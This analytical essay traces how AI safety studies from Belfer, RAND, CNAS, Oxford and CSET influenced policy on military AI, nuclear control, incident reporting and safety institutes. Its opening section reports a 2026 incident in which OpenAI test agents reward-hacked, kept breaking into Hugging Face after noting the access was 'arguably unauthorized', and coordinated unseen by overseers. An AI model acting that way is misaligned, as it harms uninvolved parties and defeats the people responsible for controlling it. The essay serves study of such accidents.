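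Many agents already had the right answers, but they had read a public description of the test and believed the scorer would also check how they had found them. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the break-in did not raise their scores. OpenAI also found that 93 percent of the questions discussed on the message board were among the 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. The agents rarely gave up, even on questions that may have had no solution.

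### Comparison with the 2021 brief

Arnold and Toner had described the central failure five years earlier. The agents were supposed to solve security problems, but they seem to have pursued a high score, and they found a way to get one that defeated the purpose of the test. This is reward hacking, which OpenAI illustrated with the same racing boat that appears in both of the 2021 briefs. Fortune (2026) reports that a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The damage was a by-product of the search for answers, just as the imaginary electricity company's software broke its turbines while pursuing profit.

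The incident was also a failure of assurance. The agents left written traces of what they were doing, but nobody with a complete picture was reading them. In July 2026 OpenAI had more than a week to step in, but did not know that there was anything to stop. Speed was therefore not the main problem, unlike in some of the 2021 scenarios, such as the one about Global Eye, where a machine acts before anyone can intervene.

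Robustness, Toner's main concern about military AI in 2021, had little to do with the harm that agents did in 2026. *AI Accidents* describes machine learning as powerful but fragile, and many of its scenarios begin when a machine misunderstands something unusual. The 2026 agents coped very well with unfamiliar systems, and they did harm because they were skilled. Less capable agents would have remained in their isolated computers. More capable AI should misread glare and bus advertisements less often, but it can also do more damage when its goal is slightly wrong.

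Another difference is what the machines understood. Arnold and Toner wrote that a human employee would know that "maximise engagement" did not justify promoting hate speech, whereas a machine could only follow its rules. Some of the agents did notice the equivalent problem. In the notes it wrote to itself while working, one called the attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized" but continued in order to get the solution. Another hesitated until a fellow agent set a deadline and told it to go ahead. Such notes do not always reliably show why a model acts as it does, but they suggest that a more precise description of the task might not have been enough, since these agents could already tell that they were probably going too far. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating had become more common during training, and that the training had then rewarded it.

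Arnold and Toner had warned about many copies of one model all making the same mistake. The agents at OpenAI instead shared discoveries, divided up the work and adopted each other's goals. A shared mistake multiplies the harm from one copy by roughly the number of copies, but copies that cooperate can do things that none of them could do alone.

The accident also happened at an unexpected point, during a test. Arnold and Toner hoped that testing would catch most reward hacking before a system entered real use, and they recommended more of it. Here the test itself harmed a company that had no part in it. Testing is still necessary, because OpenAI could not otherwise have known what its models could do. But testing a sufficiently capable agent is itself dangerous, and the national testbed that Arnold and Toner proposed would now need containment as well as data and code.

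By the definition used here, this was a loss of control because the agents acted against their operators' intentions and OpenAI did not stop them in time. It was mild, since OpenAI shut the agents down once it understood what was happening, and there is no report that anyone was hurt. The new message board is only weak evidence that the agents were resisting control in the way Bostrom feared, because they wanted help with their questions and may not have known that anyone had deliberately interfered.

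Experts disagree about how much the episode proves. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls it a clear warning shot. It contrasts the case with an earlier test in which Anthropic's Claude left its isolated computer because a simulated user had told it to, and did not attack anyone. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that the lesson is less about rogue AI than about self-serving hype, which steers regulators towards the wrong remedies. Companies do advertise how powerful their models are when they report that they are dangerous, and stronger isolation would have prevented this attack. But Klonick wrote a month before the detailed reports appeared, and their evidence that the behaviour had grown during training makes it hard to treat the incident as only a badly secured test. According to CyberScoop (2026), OpenAI itself concluded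 that alignment had failed as much as security.

Toner (2026), by then CSET's executive director and a former member of OpenAI's board, returned to the subject in a commentary for Fortune. She wrote that AI developers had long expected such an incident and still did not know how to prevent one. She no longer avoided the larger issue, and described the leading companies as trying to build machines that could outthink any human without knowing whether they could steer them. Her main complaint was that policy focused on the release of new models and ignored what companies did with them before release. She suggested regular tests of the best model inside each company, and perhaps resident inspectors like those in large banks.

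She also pointed out that the public knew of the attack only because OpenAI and Hugging Face had chosen to disclose it. The first recommendation of 2021 was meant to close this gap. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the outside researchers who investigated the attack to look only at 7 to 13 July, which left out the first messages in May and the training that had encouraged them. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains that investigators would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the company's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. An accident report of the kind Arnold and Toner had in mind, modelled on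 aviation, would record what a system did, but with agents like these, investigators also need to see how the company trained them.

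## What governments took up

Governments have since done several things these studies recommended, such as promising to keep people in charge of nuclear launches and making companies report AI incidents. It is much harder to show that the studies were the reason, because officials read many reports and also respond to the news, companies and the actions of other governments.

### What counts as evidence of influence

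A citation in an official text is strong evidence that a government used a study. It shows that someone in government read the study and relied on it for a particular point, but not that any decision would have been different without it. If a government later adopted a measure that matches the study, that is weak evidence, because the idea may have reached the government in another way. It is not evidence if the measure was already under way when the study appeared. Press coverage and academic citations show only that a study got attention.

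A match between a study and a government measure is weak evidence of influence when the measure is popular. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a study influenced a government. If the government would adopt a popular measure 90 percent of the time with that influence and 80 percent of the time without it, seeing the measure adopted should raise the reader's estimate only to 53 percent. If the measure were unusual, with a 30 percent chance of adoption with the influence and 5 percent without it, the estimate would rise to 86 percent. Most of the measures that match these studies are closer to the popular kind.

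Laws and joint statements by presidents hardly ever cite research, so a missing citation there means almost nothing. Reports written for legislators usually have many footnotes, so it is more informative when they omit a study.

Two reports of this kind are especially useful. In 2020, the Congressional Research Service, which prepares background material for members of Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a briefing with the same title as the Belfer study. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, published its final report in March 2021. The report's chapter on weapons, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, has 32 endnotes.

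| Study | Citations in these two reports | Later measures that match | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfer Center, 2017 | At least eight footnotes in the Congressional Research Service briefing | Research on AI safety and forgery, and a civilian safety institute | Strong for what Congress was told about military AI, weak for the recommendations |
| RAND, 2018 | None found | Promises of human control over nuclear weapons | Weak |
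| Oxford agenda, 2018 | None found | AI safety summits, safety institutes and an international scientific report | Weak |
| CNAS, 2016 and 2018 | At least two footnotes to Scharre's 2016 report in the same briefing | Rules and international declarations on military AI | Strong for what Congress was told about accidents, weak for policy |
| CSET, 2021 | None possible, as both reports are older | Laws on incident reporting | Weak |

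### The Belfer study in the press and in Congress

The Belfer study got a lot of attention soon after its release, but writers emphasised different parts of it. Simonite's *Wired* story, *AI Could Revolutionize War as much as Nukes* (2017), began with the failed ban on military aircraft and quoted Allen's view that armed forces had found AI just as irresistible. In October, the investment research firm 13D Research repeated the nuclear comparison in *China, Russia and the U.S. are running neck-and-neck* (2017), which presented it as part of an arms race.

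The Washington Times (2017) went further, saying in its first sentence that AI "ultimately could destroy humanity". It quoted Allen and Chan's sentence about superintelligence in full, alongside mentions of robot assassins, self-driving car bombs and swarms of exploding drones. It briefly mentioned the study's aim of preventing accidents, but the only specific recommendation it reported was that the Pentagon should develop ways to defeat an enemy's AI.

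Researchers noticed the study too. Zwetsloot (2018) put it first in a reading list on AI and international security. It appeared in the section on short- to medium-term effects, so he evidently did not regard it as a work on superintelligence.

The footnotes in the Congressional Research Service briefing are better evidence, and they show which ideas it drew on. The briefing cites Allen and Chan for the points that AI has both civilian and military uses, that it reacts far faster than people, and that it might give small countries and armed groups disproportionate influence. It also borrows a comparison about theft. A spy who steals the plans of an F-35 fighter still needs years to find the materials and learn to build one, but stolen software works immediately and anyone can copy it.

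None of the eight footnotes concerns superintelligence or extinction. The briefing put General AI "many decades" away, and its source was a guide that Allen himself wrote for the Pentagon in 2020. The claim that made the most dramatic headline in 2017 is therefore not known to have reached Congress through the study.

#### What happened to the recommendations

The US government took up less of Allen and Chan's recommendations on catastrophic risk than of their description of military AI. It does not appear to have published the study of possible treaty limits they suggested. American diplomats had been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, three years before the Belfer study, and held that existing law was sufficient. By 2020, about 30 countries wanted to ban such weapons.

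NSCAI opposed a ban on autonomous weapons for reasons that Allen and Chan would have recognised. Governments could not agree on what counted as an autonomous weapon, and inspectors could not check compliance without seeing the weapons' code, which no army would show them. The commission wanted the Defense and Energy departments to look for ways to verify compliance without revealing the code. A weapon might, for example, keep a tamper-proof record of its operation that foreign inspectors could sample if they suspected a violation. This is close to the question in Recommendation 8 of the Belfer study, but none of the chapter's 32 notes cites that study.

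The proposal for dedicated AI safety organisations in the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies had even less visible effect. In 2018 the Pentagon created a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, but its main job was to get AI into use. The Congressional Research Service wrote that perhaps the most immediate policy concern among AI analysts was the lack of an independent body to set and enforce safety standards. Allen and Chan had recommended something similar. The service plainly knew their study, but its footnote cites a conversation in October 2017 with an official at NIST. This suggests that the idea was already circulating among officials and did not depend on one report.

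The nearest later equivalents were both founded in 2023. The National Security Agency's AI Security Center works mainly on protecting AI systems from theft and tampering. NIST's AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, tests commercial models and relies largely on companies' cooperation. Neither has the power over military programmes that SUBSAFE has over submarines, the kind of authority Allen and Chan thought safety organisations needed.

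DARPA funded research related to fail-safe AI, as Allen and Chan had recommended, but much of it cannot be a response to their study. The agency invited proposals for its explainable AI programme in 2016 and announced another programme, Assured Autonomy, in August 2017. The study had appeared only a month before that announcement, so DARPA's staff must have planned Assured Autonomy earlier. In 2018 DARPA promised $2 billion for more than 20 AI programmes. By then many people were urging the government to spend more on AI, mostly because of China.

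Efforts against forgery have a similar history. DARPA was already funding research on detecting manipulated images and video when Allen and Chan recommended, in their Recommendation 11, that the National Security Agency and NIST look for countermeasures. A few months later, "deepfakes", realistic fake videos made with AI, began to spread online. A law of December 2020 directed NIST and the National Science Foundation to support research on such fakes, and in 2025 the National Security Agency published advice on attaching records of origin to images and video. NIST and the National Security Agency thus eventually did roughly what Allen and Chan had recommended, but the spread of deepfakes, which legislators could see without reading a report, is a more obvious reason than the recommendation.

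A later measure also matches the study's advice on long-term analysis, which was to cover AGI. In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress ordered the department to set up a steering committee on the future of AI and explicitly included AGI in its work. The measure is unusual enough to be some evidence that the government took up the advice, but it came eight years after the study, when the leading AI companies were themselves telling Congress that they intended to build AGI.

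### Human control of nuclear weapons

The rule that only people may decide to use nuclear weapons is the measure that best matches public concern about AI and nuclear war. It is much older than RAND's 2018 paper, though official promises multiplied in the years after that paper. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*, the National Security Council first wrote down in 1948 that the decision to use atomic weapons belonged to the president, and the Defense Department reaffirmed this in 2024.

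What changed was that governments began to apply the rule explicitly to AI:

- In March 2021 NSCAI recommended that the United States say publicly that only people could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and that it do so in the Pentagon's next Nuclear Posture Review.
- In October 2022 the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States made a joint commitment in similar terms that year.
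- In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in Peru, affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- In December 2024 Congress put a similar policy into the annual defence act. It states that the use of AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action.

The sequence is better evidence for NSCAI's influence than for RAND's. The commission named the document in which the promise should appear, and the promise appeared in the next edition. The commission did not cite Geist and Lohn in its notes on the nuclear recommendation, and it cited a Pentagon handbook for existing American policy. It also urged the government to seek the same commitment from China, whose representatives had been hesitant in unofficial talks.

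NSCAI explained why a promise that nobody can verify might still help. Each government may be tempted to automate its nuclear forces because it fears that its rivals are doing so. If leaders become more confident that their rivals are not, they have less reason to take the risk themselves. In a footnote, the commission noted that a leader might instead automate launches because he trusts machines more than his own officers, a motive that an agreement with other countries would do little to change.

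The promises also address only a small part of what worried Geist and Lohn, who were more concerned about tracking systems and faulty AI advisers than about a computer that launches missiles. A government can keep a person in the loop and still build a tracking system that frightens its rival into launching early. The word "informing" in the posture review extends the promise to the advice a president receives, but a president who followed an AI's bad advice would still be a human in the loop. Like Geist and Lohn, the commission thought AI could help with early warning, since combining data from several sensors might expose a false alarm.

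Their proposal most specific to mobile launchers was an agreement to keep weapons that could strike the launchers far away from them. Governments have moved the other way. In 2019 the United States, accusing Russia of cheating, left the treaty that had banned both countries' land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 2024 the US Army took a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines, from where they could reach the Chinese mainland.

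The 2024 defence act is the firmest of the American commitments, because a later president cannot withdraw it alone. But it states a policy and does not prohibit anything. In 2023, several members of Congress proposed a stricter bill that would have barred spending federal money to let an autonomous system launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not pass. Russia joined neither the 2022 commitment nor the 2024 statement.

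### CNAS and Pentagon policy

Scharre's 2016 report influenced at least what Congress was told about accidents. The Congressional Research Service cited it for two of its main ideas: that faster weapons could do more damage if people lost control of them, and that many AI systems might fail at the same moment in the same way. The service put the second idea next to a warning from JASON about "technical debt", by which the service meant that an army might add many AI systems, each of which seems safe enough, and create a large risk from the way they affect each other.

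The Defense Department's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces receive them. These requirements resemble Scharre's advice, but the directive dates from 2012, four years before his report. Scharre had led the group that drafted it while he worked at the Pentagon, and his report developed the thinking behind it.

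The department revised the directive in January 2023 but kept the phrase "appropriate levels". It did not adopt Scharre's stricter advice to keep a person in the loop wherever communications allow. NSCAI had also rejected a rule that a person must approve every step of an attack, arguing that it might lead commanders to choose cruder, unguided weapons and so kill more civilians. The commission preferred to vary how much supervision a weapon gets, so one that spends a long time in a city would need approval more often than one under water, where there are few people and conditions change less.

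Later work by CNAS had a clearer effect on the commission. Three of the 32 notes in the weapons chapter cite Scharre, two for his 2018 book and one for a 2021 CNAS paper he wrote with Horowitz. Horowitz and Scharre pointed out that AI could threaten stability even if armed forces solved its safety problems, since systems that worked properly might still make conflicts harder to manage. NSCAI cited the paper when it proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" with Russia and China. It based the proposal on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies accepted rules for ships and aircraft operating close to each other. The citation is strong evidence by the standard used here, but the paper appeared five years after *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*.

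The commission also suggested "automated escalation tripwires", which would stop autonomous systems from escalating a conflict in certain situations unless a person intervened. The idea closely resembles the circuit breakers that Scharre had admired on stock exchanges, but the commission gave no source for it, so the resemblance is only weak evidence that he influenced the proposal.

The commission shared Danzig's interest in making rivals' weapons safer, although his *Technology Roulette* does not appear in the chapter's notes. It wanted research on ways to stop unauthorised people from using or reprogramming an autonomous weapon, and was willing to share the results with Russia and China. It cited the precedent of the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised people from arming a nuclear weapon, which it said the United States had shared with the Soviet Union in the 1970s. It was cautious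 about the comparison because a lock makes a bomb safer without making it more destructive, while a method that makes an AI weapon more reliable may also make it a better weapon. That is the main difficulty with Danzig's proposal, and the commission could not say whether AI had any equivalent of the lock.

Internationally, the closest match to Scharre's call for common rules is a political declaration on military AI that the United States introduced in February 2023. More than 50 countries have endorsed the declaration, which is not legally binding. They agreed, among other things, to test military AI systems thoroughly and to be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. By then these ideas had many advocates, and researchers from several organisations had developed them together over years, so it makes little sense to credit them to one report. For example, a few days after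 NSCAI's report came out, CNAS held a discussion about measures to build confidence between rival armed forces. CNAS's *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021) lists the speakers as Horowitz, CSET's Helen Toner and Kerstin Vignard of UNIDIR.

### Incident reporting

In July 2021, CSET's Arnold and Toner suggested rules for reporting AI incidents. Such rules have since spread further than any other measure these studies recommended.

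| Measure | Who it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI risk framework, January 2023 | Any organisation that chooses to use it | Ways to identify, track and share information about incidents |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Providers of high-risk systems and of the most capable general models | Reports of serious incidents to the authorities |
| California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 | Developers of the most advanced models | Reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
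| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 | Developers of the most advanced models | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours |

The dates rule out some of the influence the table might suggest. The European Commission published its draft of the AI Act in April 2021, three months before CSET's brief, and the draft already included a duty to report serious incidents. In a law that took effect in January 2021, Congress ordered NIST to write its risk framework. CSET therefore did not provide the original idea for either text, though it could still have affected the details.

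The American state laws came after CSET's 2021 brief, so it could have influenced them. California's legislature acted after a group of experts convened by the governor recommended a reporting system in June 2025. Any influence from CSET more likely came through its later, more detailed work on reporting than through the brief. Legislators could also have drawn on older reporting systems. Aviation regulators had collected reports of accidents and near misses for decades, and California had required companies to tell people about stolen data since 2003.

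The state laws are also narrower than what Arnold and Toner wanted. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. A near miss counts only in particular circumstances, such as when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a much greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face incident is not known to have hurt anyone, so lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether a developer would have to report a similar case. Yet Arnold and Toner hoped other developers would learn from exactly this sort of event. They addressed the federal government, but the United States still has no general federal duty to report AI incidents.

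### Summits and safety institutes

Dafoe's agenda consists mainly of questions for researchers, so the best sign that it influenced governments would be that they began to ask the same questions. The British government did so fairly early. In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, it said that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. Officials were therefore concerned about advanced AI more than a year before ChatGPT, and the later public alarm cannot explain their concern. It did not necessarily come from Dafoe's agenda, though, because Bostrom's book was then seven years old and other British researchers had been making similar arguments to the government for years.

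In November 2023 Britain held the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. Britain announced an AI Safety Institute at about the same time, and several other countries founded their own. The governments at the summit also commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of scientists led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning. Its first full edition, in January 2025, discussed loss of control and the pressure that competition puts on safety, both central to Dafoe's agenda.

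Some regulations also measure computing power, one of the inputs to AI progress that Dafoe wanted researchers to track. The EU AI Act presumes that a general model poses a systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. An order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. But computing power is an obvious measure, because companies already know how much they use and other researchers had published estimates for years.

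These events are weak evidence that Dafoe's agenda had influence, because a government would have had good reasons to hold the summit without it. ChatGPT had made the technology familiar to hundreds of millions of people, and leading scientists had publicly compared the danger to nuclear war a few months before the summit.

Governments have also answered mainly the easier of his questions. They have paid for tests, forecasts and reviews of the evidence, which require little sacrifice from anyone. Even the weakest of the four international institutions he described would set safety standards for the world. The safety institutes share methods and sometimes test models together, but they cannot impose a standard on a company in another country. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to emphasise crime and national security. No government has won acceptance from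 both the United States and China for an international body with the power to inspect AI laboratories and shut them down.

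## People, money and timing as explanations of influence

A study can affect a government without anyone citing it, because the people who wrote or commissioned it may later work there. Several people behind these studies moved to the Pentagon, the White House or leading AI companies, and their careers could explain some influence that footnotes don't show.

### Six careers

| Person | Part in the studies | Later career |
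|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Commissioned the Belfer study as director of IARPA | Founded CSET, worked in the White House, and now runs RAND |
| Gregory Allen | Co-wrote the Belfer study | Worked on strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then moved to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank |
| Andrew Lohn | Co-wrote RAND's paper of 2018 | Moved to CSET, and spent a period on the National Security Council's staff |
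| Helen Toner | Co-wrote CSET's briefs of 2021 | Sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, and now runs CSET |
| Allan Dafoe | Wrote the Oxford agenda | Joined Google DeepMind, where he has worked on safety and governance |
| Richard Danzig | Reviewed a draft of the Belfer study and wrote *Technology Roulette* | Still writes on technology and security, including a RAND paper on AI and cybersecurity in 2025 |

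Matheny connects more of these studies than anyone else. He had worked at Oxford before he joined IARPA, and in 2007 he published *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, which argued that reducing this risk could be very cost-effective. As the Belfer study's client, he had therefore taken extinction seriously for a decade, which may be one reason Allen and Chan treated it as a plausible danger six months after JASON had dismissed it.

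Matheny also co-led the national plan for AI research that the White House published in 2016 and was a member of NSCAI, the congressional commission on AI, according to CSET's *Jason Matheny*. He left CSET for the White House in March 2021. He led White House policy on technology and national security before taking over RAND in July 2022 (*Jason Matheny Biography*, 2023). He was still RAND's president in October 2026, when it announced a new chair in Taiwan policy (RAND, 2026).

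He was one of NSCAI's 15 commissioners, yet the commission's chapter on autonomous weapons does not cite the Belfer study, which he had ordered. He may have raised the study's ideas in meetings, which would leave no footnote, or he may have found other sources more useful. Counting citations cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

Allen's career shows that authors who take office may not put their recommendations into practice. He had called for dedicated AI safety organisations in the Defense Department, but then joined a Pentagon centre whose main job was to get AI into use. Officials have to work on their department's priorities, and no safety organisation with strong powers followed.

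Toner's seat on OpenAI's board gave her a vote on who ran a leading AI company, which none of the other authors had. In November 2023 she and three other directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and Toner left the board. Allen and Chan had concluded from the history of nuclear weapons that safety bodies need enough authority to win internal fights. OpenAI's board formally had that authority, but the staff and investors could make it too damaging to use.

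Dafoe also went to a company, so any effect he had there would not show up in government documents. In May 2024 he helped announce Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which sets rules for testing models for dangerous abilities and deciding what precautions to take. A central question of his agenda had been whether a laboratory has the time and incentive to use safety methods. At DeepMind he could work on that question directly, although his employer had competitors.

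These links make the studies less independent than a list of five institutions suggests. Danzig had read Allen and Chan's draft before he wrote his own report, and Toner had been an affiliate of Dafoe's research group before joining Matheny at CSET. Any agreement among them that accidents deserved more attention is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

### A "RAND Corporation for AI"

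In their 2017 Belfer study, Allen and Chan called for the Defense Department to pay for long-term analysis of AI and for the creation of a "RAND Corporation for AI". The Air Force had helped create RAND after the Second World War, and RAND researchers developed much of the theory of nuclear deterrence. Eighteen months after the study came out, the person who had commissioned it founded CSET to advise the government on AI and security.

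This sequence is only weak evidence of the study's influence. Matheny may have wanted such an institution all along, and he was in a position to discuss it with Allen and Chan. In that case, the idea would have come from the client. CSET also differed from what the study proposed. Allen and Chan wanted the Pentagon to pay for the new analysts, but a private foundation funded CSET, and the centre did not specialise in the long-term questions about AGI that they had listed.

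The foundation was Open Philanthropy, called Coefficient Giving since November 2025, which gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It explained the grant in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, which cites Danzig's *Technology Roulette* but does not mention the Belfer study. Open Philanthropy agreed with Danzig that officials concentrated too much on technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents or "emergent effects".

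Danzig used "emergent" for properties of a whole system that no single part has, and gave the First World War as an example of an emergent consequence of new technology. Open Philanthropy thought AI might have similar effects, such as arms races or "use it or lose it" first strikes. Geist and Lohn had described the danger of such strikes in the case of mobile missiles.

Open Philanthropy's grant for CSET is the clearest case of funding that followed one of these studies. But Open Philanthropy had already paid for outreach about *Technology Roulette*, so it evidently liked Danzig's argument before it decided on the grant. It might have made the same grant if he had never written the report.

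### The money

The largest grants that Open Philanthropy made to the institutions behind these studies were as follows.

| Recipient | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 2018 | Up to about £13.4 million |
| CSET | January 2019 | $55 million over five years |
| CSET | January 2021 | $8 million |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38.9 million over three years |
| RAND | 2023 | $16 million in total |
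| RAND | 2025 | $2.5 million |

For its first few years CSET depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy, which gave it three grants totaling almost $102 million. CSET gave a slightly higher figure for the last grant, $42 million, and said that the center relied on money from outside the university. It has also had other donors. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records $3 million in March 2022 for work on AI and cybersecurity, and the foundation gave another $275,000 in October 2024.

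In 2019 Open Philanthropy said that the grant might be premature, since so little was known about the benefits and risks of advanced AI. It also worried that CSET might draw attention to AI and so lead to premature and harmful regulation, and it said it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. Matheny left in March 2021, and five months later Open Philanthropy made the $38.9 million grant, which suggests that CSET no longer depended on its founder.

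RAND's position is different because it has many other sponsors. RAND's *How We Are Funded* reports more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors, and says that American federal agencies and other public or non-profit bodies sponsor most of its research. It also claims that none of this research has a commercial, partisan or ideological bias. RAND's revenue is several hundred million dollars a year, so $16 million was a few percent of it, but that was enough to matter a great deal to the small part of RAND that studies advanced AI.

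The Oxford institute's history shows that a generous donor is not enough. By its own account, the institute faced growing "administrative headwinds" from the university's Faculty of Philosophy, which stopped it from raising money or hiring in 2020. The faculty later decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, five months after governments held the first AI Safety Summit, when officials were becoming interested in its subject. Dafoe's group survived because it had left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI.

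Open Philanthropy's money also does little to explain the influence of the earliest studies. The Belfer study and Scharre's 2016 report have the most official citations, which are the best evidence of influence, and neither is known to have had a grant from Open Philanthropy. The foundation did more to shape what came later, by paying for institutions and for people who could advise officials when they started asking about AI.

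### The criticism of 2023

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the story in Fortune. Three senators who were helping Majority Leader Chuck Schumer prepare AI legislation each had one of these fellows in his office. A fourth fellow, in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict technology companies now.

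Many of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, co-founded by Remco Zwetsloot, whose 2018 reading list began with the Belfer study. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Horizon received its first $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good, and many of its members consider AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity.

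Lazzaro wrote that Open Philanthropy was wielding influence "covertly". This is partly unfair, because the foundation publishes the amounts and dates of its grants. But a voter who read that a senator was worried about AI would have had no reason to suspect that a foundation paid one of the senator's advisers. There was also a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and both companies could have benefited from a rule that made it harder to enter the AI business.

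In December 2023 Politico made a more specific claim, that RAND had helped to write President Biden's executive order on AI. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, took up the claim in a letter to Matheny, published by the committee (2024). He argued that RAND's role was "outsized", and that the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official, Jeff Alstott, had made to a Senate subcommittee six weeks before Biden signed it. Cruz also noted that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million that year and that Matheny was a trustee of the body that oversees Anthropic.

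The evidence supports some of this. According to Cruz, Matheny acknowledged before the order was signed that RAND was helping with it, and Politico reported that RAND staff had supplied substantial drafts. Help with drafting is much stronger evidence of influence than a resemblance between a study and a law. RAND's spokespeople replied that it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions, and told Fox News that Matheny personally had "no role" in writing the order.

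Other parts of Cruz's letter are weaker. Matheny had left Anthropic's trust in December 2023, nine months before the letter, and Anthropic said he did so to prevent conflicts with RAND's policy work. Cruz also claimed that the order protected powerful companies, but its reporting duty applied only to the largest models, so it would have burdened the biggest companies and spared small ones. He spent several paragraphs accusing RAND of helping the government censor social media, which has no bearing on who wrote the order.

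A similar dispute concerns Ben Buchanan, who led CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Matheny hired him for the White House in 2021 under a law that lets the government borrow staff from universities. Buchanan then helped design the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep.

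Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed the university every month, so Open Philanthropy was not paying for his government work. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had broken no law or ethics rule and had taken orders only from Biden and his senior aides. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner conceded that donors often support people who already agree with them, and that their money does not necessarily dictate anyone's opinions.

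If a foundation looks for analysts who already worry about AI, a link between its grants and their advice is to be expected, even if the grants changed nobody's mind. The money could still affect policy by determining whose advice officials hear most often. Someone with equally good arguments about biased policing software but no rich donor would be less likely to work in a senator's office.

This access had limited results, however. Fellows worked for the senators in charge of preparing a general law on AI safety, but Congress has not passed one. The executive order that RAND helped to write lasted 15 months. Export controls on chips have lasted longer in some form, although Trump's administration withdrew one of Biden's main rules.

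### Five explanations

Several explanations could account for why governments used some studies more than others. Each fits at least one case and fails in another.

| Explanation | A study that fits | A study that does not |
|---|---|---|
| It had a government client | Belfer, 2017: IARPA's director commissioned it, and Congress's research service cited it at least eight times | Scharre, 2016: he wrote it for a think tank's own project, and the research service cited it too |
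| An agency could carry out its recommendations | CSET, 2021: several governments now require reports of AI incidents | Belfer, 2017: the Pentagon could have set up a strong AI safety organisation, but did not |
| It used present-day language | Scharre, 2016: he wrote about weapons such as the Patriot | RAND, 2018: Geist and Lohn set superintelligence aside, but neither the research service's briefing nor NSCAI's weapons chapter cited them |
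| Its authors entered office | Horowitz and Scharre's CNAS paper of 2021: Horowitz joined the Pentagon in 2022, and his office worked on its new policies for autonomous weapons | Belfer, 2017: Allen joined the Pentagon, but his safety proposals made little progress |
| Opinion changed after ChatGPT | Oxford, 2018: governments began to hold summits and found safety institutes in 2023 | Belfer, 2017: Congress's research service was citing it two years before ChatGPT |

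If a government agency commissions a study, at least one official will probably read it. But officials commission work on subjects that already interest them, so such a study also has a more receptive audience than most. RAND normally works for clients, but it paid for its 2018 paper on AI and nuclear war from donations and its own income. If an agency had commissioned the paper, more officials might have used it, though that agency would probably have been worried about the subject already.

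The Belfer study is a better test of whether language explains influence than a comparison between studies. It covers both present-day dangers and superintelligence, but the Congressional Research Service used only the material on present-day dangers. Both parts had the same authors, publisher and date, so none of these can explain the choice.

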